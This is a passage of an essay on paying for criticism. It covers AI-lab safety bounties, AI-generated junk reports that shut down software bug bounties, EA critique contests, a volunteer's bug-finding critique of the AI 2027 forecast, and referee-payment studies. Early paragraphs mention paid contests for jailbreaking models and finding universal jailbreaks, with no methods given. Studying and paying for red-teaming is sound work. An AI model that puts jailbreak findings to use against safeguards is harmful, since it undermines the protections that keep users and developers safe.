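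The closest precedent was a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 people $500 each in credit for its services. A researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mostly blamed the contest's design. The researcher would instead ask each entrant for several examples of one specific problem. The current programs also narrow the request, but by stating which faults count.

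The expectation about talent has some support. In 2025, Anthropic invited people from its 2024 program back to test safeguards on an unreleased system. This resembles one of the three designs that Rethink Priorities recommended, in which companies give trusted testers special access. The Rethink Priorities report estimated that security bounties attract about one participant per $50 of prize money, but Anthropic's week-long challenge paid out about $160 per participant.

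Its preferred design was for an independent body to define dangerous behavior and pay members of the public up to $1 million for eliciting it. By default, the organizers would publish every submission they considered safe to release. No major program works quite like this. The closest is a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, which offers $300,000 for jailbreaking models from several leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest relaunched only in October, so it is too early to judge.

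The hope that bounties would produce vivid public examples has fared worst. Rethink Priorities warned that if companies required secrecy, a bounty could pay people to keep quiet about examples they would otherwise have published. The highest-paying safety bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic now require secrecy. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can earn $50,000 for reporting it to OpenAI but nothing for posting it online. Secrecy helps prevent misuse, but it leaves policymakers with less evidence of what can go wrong.

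The other main cost the report expected from a trial was the organizers' time. In 2026 that cost overwhelmed several bounties for ordinary software.

### A minute to write and hours to check

Turso, a company that makes database software, offered $1,000 for any bug that someone could show would corrupt data. Five people collected in almost a year, according to AI Productivity's *AI Spam Submissions Killed Turso's $1,000 Bug Bounty Program*, so the rewards cost only about $5,000. Turso closed the program in May 2026, which Costa (2026), in *The Wonders of AI*, blamed on "the slop machine", meaning people who use AI to produce worthless reports in bulk. Each report took perhaps a minute to generate, but Turso's staff needed hours to read and answer it.

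Google had the same trouble, despite having far more money and staff. On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of faults in its open-source products, for which it had paid rewards of $100 to $31,337. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a Google statement that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Google had complained in March about reports of bugs that didn't exist. The pause does not cover its separate program for AI products. Google expects to give an update in early 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

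A hypothetical project shows how an open offer can start losing money without paying a single extra reward. The project pays $1,000 for a valid report, which prevents $10,000 of damage, so each one is worth $9,000 after the reward. Checking any report, valid or not, takes three hours and costs $300. If *p* is the share of reports that are valid, the project comes out ahead only when

*p* × $9,000 > $300,

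which means that more than one report in 30 has to be valid. With 100 reports, of which 10 are valid, the project gains $90,000, spends $30,000 on checking and is $60,000 better off. Then AI tools raise the number of reports to 500, and still only 10 are valid. Checking now costs $150,000, and the project loses $60,000.

If a report takes a minute to generate and costs the sender $1, the sender gains on average by submitting it whenever it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of winning the $1,000 reward. Senders whose reports succeed between one time in 1,000 and one time in 30 therefore make money but cost the project more than they contribute. A larger reward widens this range. At $2,000, a one in 2,000 chance is enough for the sender, while the project needs one valid report in about 27.

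Real projects can receive an even smaller share of valid reports. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received seven submissions within 16 hours in January. Some described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro (2026). The project had already received 20 submissions that year. The founder closed the bounty to remove the incentive for poor reports. Until then, the bounty had been a good deal, paying a little over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, by The Stack's figures.

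### Deposits, proofs and screening

A project could discourage bad reports by requiring a deposit and returning it for valid ones. In the example above, a deposit of about $33 would make reporting unprofitable for anyone whose reports succeed less than one time in 30. But this assumes that senders know their odds. Someone who believes whatever an AI model tells them about a bug will pay the deposit and still waste three hours of the project's time. A deposit also gives the sponsor a small reason to reject valid reports, and it deters students and people in poor countries more than professionals.

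Requiring proof works better if a machine can check it. Suppose each report has to include a program that triggers the fault on a test computer, and running it costs $5. The project can process all 500 reports for $2,500. Turso had asked for a demonstration, but its staff still had to read and understand what people sent. OpenAI pays extra for reliable proof because it helps engineers isolate a fault and see its effects. Pogorelec describes an OpenAI team that uses the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. This may help explain why OpenAI could raise its security rewards a month after Google's pause.

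Sponsors can also screen participants or their reports. OpenAI and Anthropic screen applicants for their biology bounties, and OpenAI's security program gives larger bonuses to people in higher loyalty tiers. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of the bounty platform HackerOne, told The Stack that sponsors can limit machine-written reports without ending bounties, but that open-source projects have little money and want to stay open to everyone.

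The June critic suggested using AI models to grade submissions. In the example, a filter that removes 90 percent of invalid reports but also one of the 10 valid ones would leave 58 to check. The project would then gain about $64,000, slightly more than before the surge in reports. Losing one valid report is well worth it for ordinary bugs, but less so for AI safety, where that report might describe a danger nobody has thought of, and so look least like the reports that earned money before.

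### When the submission is an essay

Judges have to read an essay to assess it, because they can't test it on a computer. The 2022 EA panel cast nearly 800 votes on 341 entries. If each vote took an hour, at $100 an hour, the judges' time was worth about $80,000, compared with $120,000 in prizes. Judging five times as many entries to the same standard would raise that to about $400,000. A deadline limits how long entries keep arriving, and a fixed prize fund limits what the sponsor pays out, but neither reduces the time it takes to read each essay.

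An hour is also far too little to check many claims. GiveWell, for example, consulted three specialists about the anemia cutoffs in Kulgod's entry. An AI model can quickly write 50 critiques that each cite a real study and propose a plausible correction, and some of them may be right. GiveWell's $500 payments to entrants who won nothing larger were a kind gesture in 2022, but today they would encourage anyone with a chatbot to enter as often as the rules allowed.

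The remedies used for software bounties don't work well for essays. Requiring a deposit or prior experience might have kept out Bates, a newcomer to EA who won the most money in the 2022 contest. An AI filter trained on past winners would probably favor essays that resemble them, which would put critics of the sponsor's assumptions at a disadvantage. Sponsors can ask for proof only when the target of the criticism is precise enough. For example, they could ask for a modified copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet or a computer-checkable counterexample to a mathematical conjecture.

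The simplest protection is to limit each person to one or two entries. But the sponsor has to know who is entering to enforce that limit, and the 2022 organizers offered anonymity because some critics were afraid to give their names. A trusted third party could check identities and pass the essays on without names, though this would add some expense and delay.

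## Does paid criticism differ from volunteer criticism?

The prize money in the 2022 EA contest averaged about $352 across its 341 entries. A researcher who earns $2,000 a week makes that in seven hours. The other large contests offered more per entry, but none offered nearly enough to pay for a long investigation.

| Contest | Prize money per entry | Hours at $50 an hour | Entries that won something |
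|---|---|---|---|
| EA criticism contest, 2022 | $352 | 7 | 9% |
| ELK, 2022 | $1,391 | 28 | 28% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $1,667 | 33 | 4% |
| GiveWell, 2022 (without the $20,000 for an earlier critique) | $2,031 | 41 | All |

Harwood and Gillen needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in one mathematical proof, even with the whole proof available. Someone who gave up three weeks of pay, or $6,000, to enter the EA contest would have needed to expect 17 times the average payout to break even. For Open Philanthropy's contest, the multiple was about 3.6. A strong entrant could reasonably hope to beat an average that includes many weak entries, but could not be sure how a panel would vote.

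The prizes were therefore poor pay for the work, but they may have worked better as a way for critics to get read. At least two judges scored every eligible entry in the EA contest, while an ordinary forum post may never reach anyone who can act on it. A grantee who criticizes a funder unprompted may also look disloyal, but the same essay looks cooperative if the funder asked for it. If people enter mainly because they will be read and have permission to criticize, a sponsor could get similar entries for much less money by promising that a named person will read and answer each one. No sponsor seems to have tested this by running the same contest with and without prizes.

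The contests can't show what effect the money had, partly because they accepted earlier work. Lin wrote the prizewinning review of the biological anchors report two months before the EA contest's final rules came out. Open Philanthropy accepted entries published from September 23, 2022, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, but didn't announce the full rules until the following March. Accepting earlier work was fair to people who had finished early, but it mixes essays written for the prizes with essays that would have existed anyway. If half of the 341 EA entries would have appeared without a contest, the organizers paid about $700 for each additional entry, and if 90 percent would have, they paid about $3,500.

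A sponsor could measure this fairly cheaply. It could list 40 documents it wants checked, flip a coin for each, and attach a $2,000 prize to each one that gets heads. Six months later, it would count the serious errors critics had found in each group. The main complication is that critics might abandon the unpaid documents for the paid ones, which would make the prizes look more productive than they were.

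### A critique in someone's spare time

The best-known recent volunteer critique in AI safety is about AI 2027, a forecast scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems become superhuman during 2027 and automate the economy within a year or two. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the group's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

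To show that 2027 was plausible, the group also published a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. This *time horizon* had been doubling every few months.

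In June, titotal published a critique of the model that was almost as long as the group's own write-up. Titotal, who had earlier complained that other critics of EA were often hostile or lazy, is a computational physicist and wrote the critique in their spare time.

The first target was a curve to which the forecasters gave 40 to 45 percent of the probability. On this curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If T is the length of the first doubling and d is the ratio between one doubling and the next, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

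T + Td + Td² + … = T / (1 − d).

With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, this comes to 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. The formula doesn't include the starting point, so an AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could manage tasks lasting 15 minutes. Peter Johnson, another volunteer, had already joked on Reddit that the model would get from "a sloth with an abacus" to superhuman AI within a few years.

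The forecasters replied that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve to the right. This is a fair answer to the sloth example, but the date still depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which the forecasters treated as certain in their original model. At 8 percent, the 45 months become 56, and at 5 percent they become 90.

Titotal also checked the model against the past by running it backwards. The model assumes that AI tools speed up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025 and, in the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Run back to 2022, it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were making research about 40% slower than it would have been without them.

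The cause was a bug. Halfway between the two dates, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part of each factor above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The bug made the simulated AI speed up its own development much too early.

Other findings concerned presentation. Members of the group had widely shared a graph as their prediction, but it did not come from the model. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves. Titotal also drew six curves that could each be a reasonable reading of METR's data. In some, superhuman coders arrive in about a year, and in one they never arrive.

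### What the forecasters changed

The group agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of its arguments for the fast curve, and at first said the critique would not significantly move its median. Lifland later edited that reply to say it might.

By December the group had corrected its model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing the bug alone made the median arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and a few small ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

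The forecasters still rejected most of the critique. They thought they should have put more weight on the fast curve, not less, because by their definition an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power, the curve has to shoot up eventually. Titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, but the two sides were partly using different definitions. The forecasters' horizon compares an AI with people, so it can be infinite even if some tasks remain too hard for the AI.

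The same month, the group released a replacement model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to lower estimates of how far AI speeds up research before that point, which is the part of the old model that contained the bug. The group was already rebuilding the model, so the whole change can't be credited to titotal. A later date also isn't necessarily more accurate, since a bug can cancel out another mistake. But the nine months can be traced to titotal's criticism as clearly as any change can be traced to the paid contests.

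The group had advertised a bounty for corrections and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, so this critique was not purely unpaid either. The bounty seems unlikely to have been the reason for titotal's work, because $500 would cover only ten hours at the rate used above. Titotal had been content to wait for the forecast to fail, but grew alarmed as it kept spreading and people began to base life decisions on it.

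Still, the group spent only $1,000, and its own probability for 2027 fell by 25 points, mostly because of criticism from two people who were annoyed with it. The Future Fund had offered $500,000 to anyone who could move its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20 percent to 10. The claims differ, and the Future Fund wanted a much more fundamental argument, but a sponsor who publishes its code can evidently get a large correction for little money.

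To engage its critics, the group also held a contest for rival scenarios, to which titotal contributed "Slopworld", and offered bets. Jan Kulveit, who had won $1,000 in the EA contest, agreed to pay $800 if AI 2027 proves more accurate than an older forecast by one of the same people, and to receive $100 if it doesn't. Those terms make sense only for someone at least 89 percent sure of winning. A critic who bets is paid for being right and doesn't have to impress the target, but the bet gives the target no reasons to change its mind.

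### Different targets

Titotal's work compares well with anything the contests bought. But it is one of the best volunteer critiques, so a fair comparison is with Bates's rebuilt spreadsheet rather than the average contest entry, and it doesn't show that volunteers write better criticism. Both critics came from professions that use models every day, and both examined work whose calculations were public. Lifland also checked titotal's draft for factual errors. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that the way to get criticism this good is to post a long wrong answer and then listen to the responses.

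Two differences may be due to the money. The first is that volunteers are free to criticize a model without offering an alternative. Titotal declined to offer one, saying it would probably be shaky too, and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters objected that people have to base their decisions on something. The judges of the EA contest preferred constructive entries, so titotal would have had a reason there to invent an alternative or play down the lack of one.

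The second difference is in the choice of target. Volunteers tend to criticize what irritates them, and a scenario with a million visitors irritates a lot of people. One reply to titotal, *The practical value of flawed models*, complains that the critique targeted the few people who may be overreacting to AI instead of the many who are doing nothing about it. Titotal is free to choose a target, but when volunteers choose their own, some documents go unchecked. Prizes can direct attention to documents that are important but dull. Few people will ever feel provoked by an estimate of how much good iron does in Indian flour, but Kulgod checked one for GiveWell's contest.

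Many critics work on salary rather than for prizes or as volunteers. McGuire, Dupret and Plant wrote their deworming critique as part of their jobs at the Happier Lives Institute. It influenced GiveWell more clearly than any contest entry did. A salary from an organization that disagrees with the target pays for months of work and is outside the target's control.

### Paying referees

Randomized experiments on paid criticism come mainly from scientific journals. The largest, *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014), randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had six weeks to send a report, and another had four. A third had four weeks and would receive $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

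The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, even though referees faced no penalty for missing it. The $100 payment cut it by about another eight days. Publicity had a smaller effect and worked best on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. Chetty and colleagues found little sign that referees had put off work for other journals to earn the money.

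In an earlier study with similar results, the median wait for a first response fell from 90 days to 70 when a journal paid its referees, according to *Duration and quality of the peer review process*. The share of authors who waited more than six months also fell, from 16 percent to 1 percent.

The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* tried a larger payment. From September 2023 to March 2024 it invited 715 reviewers, alternating every two weeks between offering $250 and offering nothing. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* reports that 53 percent accepted with the offer and 48 percent without, and the paid reviews arrived a day sooner on average. A five-point gap could easily be chance in a trial this size, but *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) also reports a modest rise in the share of invited reviewers who completed a review.

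Even if the effect is real, it was expensive. For every 100 people invited, the offer persuaded about five who would otherwise have refused, but the journal owed $250 to each of the 53 who accepted, assuming they all finished. The total is $13,250, or about $2,650 for each additional review. Prizes have the same problem when they go to people who would have written their essays for free.

Editors graded 205 of the 333 reports and found no difference in quality. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) explains that a score of 50 or less on the editors' scale means the reviewer seems not to have read the paper, and a score in the 70s means the comments helped the editor reach a decision. The scale measures how useful a report is to an editor, so a referee who missed a fatal error could still get a good grade.

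*Biology Open* reported a much bigger change: reviews arrived in 4.6 working days when it paid $284 each, compared with 38 days when it didn't pay. Money alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since $250 had little effect at the other journal. A journal that sets up a paid service usually also changes how it recruits reviewers and what it asks of them.

These results apply best to criticism of a single alignment proposal. A critic of Christiano's plan, like a referee, had one text to read and a technical question to answer. The finding that a deadline with no penalty did more than $100 is also useful, because every contest combines a deadline with money and the deadline is free. A sponsor could announce a month for criticizing one document, promise replies, and see what criticism arrives.

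Findings from journals that paid referees carry over poorly to essays about a whole movement. A journal chooses its referees and tells them what to read, while the hardest part of criticizing EA may be choosing what to criticize. The journals also paid for any finished report, whatever it said, so we can't learn from them what happens when only the best reports earn money. The payments may also have been too small for us to learn much from them. *The present and future of peer review* dismisses most payments to referees as tokens that don't change how carefully referees work, and cites a survey in which 41 percent of researchers said they review because it is part of their job.

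### Dissent on request

A contest that asks for red teaming may get arguments that their writers don't believe. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether sincerity matters by comparing discussion groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member was assigned to argue the same position as a devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters led the others to come up with more and better solutions, even when compared with devil's advocates whom the group knew to hold the view they were arguing. Playing the role itself seems to have weakened the effect, perhaps because listeners felt they didn't have to take the argument seriously.

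This is a reason to worry about the EA contest's request that red teamers label their work. The label is honest, but it may give readers an excuse to dismiss the argument. How much the label matters depends on what is being criticized. A counterexample to an alignment proposal works whether or not the person describing it is sincere, and ARC's breaker doesn't have to believe that the imagined world is likely. An essay arguing that EA has the wrong idea of a good life relies more on readers' willingness to take an unfamiliar view seriously, and they may stop reading early if they suspect the writer doesn't believe it.

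Most paid critics are not devil's advocates, though. Nemeth's role-players argued what the experimenters told them to, whereas contest entrants chose their own arguments, and many had held them for years. Her groups also talked face to face, where people notice conviction more easily than in writing.

### When money replaces other motives

Small payments can lead to worse work than no payment. In Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), students took a 50-question test. Those who earned nothing for correct answers got about 28 right, those who earned a tiny amount for each got about 23, and those who earned ten times that amount got about 35. A common explanation is that unpaid people see the task as a challenge or a favor, and a tiny payment makes it seem like a badly paid job.

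Criticism could suffer in the same way, since many critics write out of curiosity, anger or a sense of duty. But the evidence on peer review is mixed. In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues found that rewarding people acting as referees made their reviewing worse. Chetty and colleagues found no such effect among real referees. After the journal stopped offering the $100, the referees who had received the offer were no slower than those given only the four-week deadline.

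The only clear anecdote from the contests themselves comes from Leech, who wrote that the best criticism of EA in 2022 was never entered in the contest because it would have been "unseemly for the author to win". The prize evidently deterred that author from entering, but not from writing the criticism. A sponsor could avoid this by letting winners give the money to charity, or by letting entrants decline it in advance and still get the judges' comments.

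A prize also differs from the payments in the student experiment because few entrants receive it. Losing might do more than winning to discourage later criticism. Nine out of ten entrants to the EA contest got no money for their essays and usually no feedback. Those who wrote to help the movement might feel that it considered their help worthless. Nobody has checked whether people who lost these contests went on to write less criticism than similar people who never entered.

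### Whom the critic has to please

Leech complained that the EA contest turned ordinary disagreements into more hostile "capital-c Criticisms". Leech thought that a critique differs from a proposed improvement largely in tone and in whether the writer is playing to an audience. In Leech's view, many entrants simply disagreed about which causes matter most and expressed it angrily, as if anger gave the argument more weight.

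Volunteers exaggerate too. Titotal put the word "bad" in the title of the critique, and Mowshowitz, while grateful for the substance, pointed out that readers would have noticed the disagreement without that word. The forecasters then spent part of their reply on whether their model was bad, which nobody can settle and which doesn't affect when a superhuman coder will arrive. A volunteer who wants readers has as much reason to exaggerate as an entrant who wants a prize. The contest may have made this worse for writers who had a suggestion and could only get paid for it by presenting it as an attack.

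The opposite distortion is reluctance to offend someone with money, which isn't specific to EA or to contests. *When peer review drags on* notes that junior researchers can feel at risk when they sign a review of a senior colleague's work. For people in the field who depend on grants, a prize hardly changes the risk, and the invitation to criticize may even help a little.

Outside critics such as Titotal, who publishes under a pseudonym and doesn't need a grant from anybody in AI safety, have nothing to gain by pleasing the target of their criticism unless the target offers a prize and judges the entries itself. A contest can therefore make its most independent critics slightly less independent. Sponsors could limit this damage by letting someone else judge outsiders' entries, or by paying for errors that anyone can verify. For example, anyone could check Titotal's point against the AI Futures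 Project that 0.6 is less than 1.

### Paying afterwards

A retroactive prize might avoid some of these problems. If critics don't know about a prize, it can't influence their tone or choice of target, but it also can't have caused them to do the work. GiveWell's $20,000 for the Happier Lives Institute's critique and Open Philanthropy's $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded organizations that had already paid their staff to do the research. Such awards can encourage criticism only if other people see them and start to expect more awards.

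The Corrigibility Research Fund is trying to create that expectation. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, manages the fund as a volunteer. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, provided money to start it. The fund planned to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, about half as ordinary grants and half as prizes for work published that year. It scheduled $40,000 in prizes for the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December.

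Nobody has to apply for a prize. Harms searches forums and paper archives and takes suggestions by email, which saves researchers time and lets the fund reward people previously unknown to it. The same piece can win more than once, possibly in later years. A researcher might get a typical grant of $5,000 to $35,000 to start a project, then a prize if the result is good.

Criticism can win money from the fund, although it is not a criticism contest. Harms wants research on where corrigibility breaks down and on its risks, and welcomes arguments that other definitions of it are better than his own. He is less likely to fund work that makes the idea look safer than it is. He also asks applicants not to dress up their work in deliberately critical language, which would have been good advice for the EA contest too. But Harms, whose position is well known, decides what to fund, subject to approval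 by the organization that holds the money, so a critic who thinks the whole idea of corrigibility is mistaken has to trust him to be fair.

The expected payment is also small. Suppose a researcher thinks a critique deserves $10,000, with an 80 percent chance that the fund will still have money when the critique is finished and a 25 percent chance that Harms will choose it. The expected payment is $2,000, or a week's pay, and the researcher needs other income in the meantime. Harms would like investors to pay researchers early in return for a share of any later prize. This moves the risk to someone who can afford it, but the investor then has to predict the judge's taste as well.

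In July 2026 Oscar Delaney made a broader case for paying after the fact in AI safety, arguing that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed, when judges can easily verify success, and when publicity helps. By these standards he favored prizes for hardware that verifies what a data center is computing, and thought policy research was a poor fit. He doubted that anyone could specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a strictly technical prize.

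Applied to criticism, his test favors the narrow kinds. A sponsor can verify a counterexample to a conjecture or a bug in a forecasting model, but can't predict who will find it. An essay arguing that EA should make decisions more democratically is much harder to verify, which is a reason to pay its author in advance with a grant rather than ask a panel later whether the author was right.

Delaney also pointed out that donors whose investments are growing quickly can afford more if they wait, and that better AI systems may later take over some of the judging. A donor whose money doubles in a year could offer a $20,000 prize then instead of a $10,000 grant now. This helps only if the investments do grow, and the critic has to wait to be paid. One commenter on his proposal thought that people overrate how much prize size matters. The commenter said Astral Codex Ten's book review contest was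 very good at finding new writers, while Open Philanthropy's far larger prizes had disappointing results, and thought sponsors would do better to seek out likely entrants and give them quick feedback.

The best reason to wait before rewarding criticism is that its value often becomes clear only later. The AI Futures Project settled on $500 for titotal in June 2025, when it still expected its median to stay roughly the same. Six months later, it knew that one of the corrections had moved that median by nine months. The EA judges turned down Rone's essay on Sam Bankman-Fried's money weeks before FTX collapsed, and a panel meeting a year later would surely have read it differently.

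Prizes awarded in hindsight may reward luck. If 100 critics each predict the downfall of a different donor and one donor goes to prison, the critic who named that donor may win with a guess. Judges can reduce this risk by asking what the critic knew at the time and whether the reasoning was sound. Sponsors can also pay a modest sum when a critique appears and decide on the rest a year later, after the target has had time to answer it.
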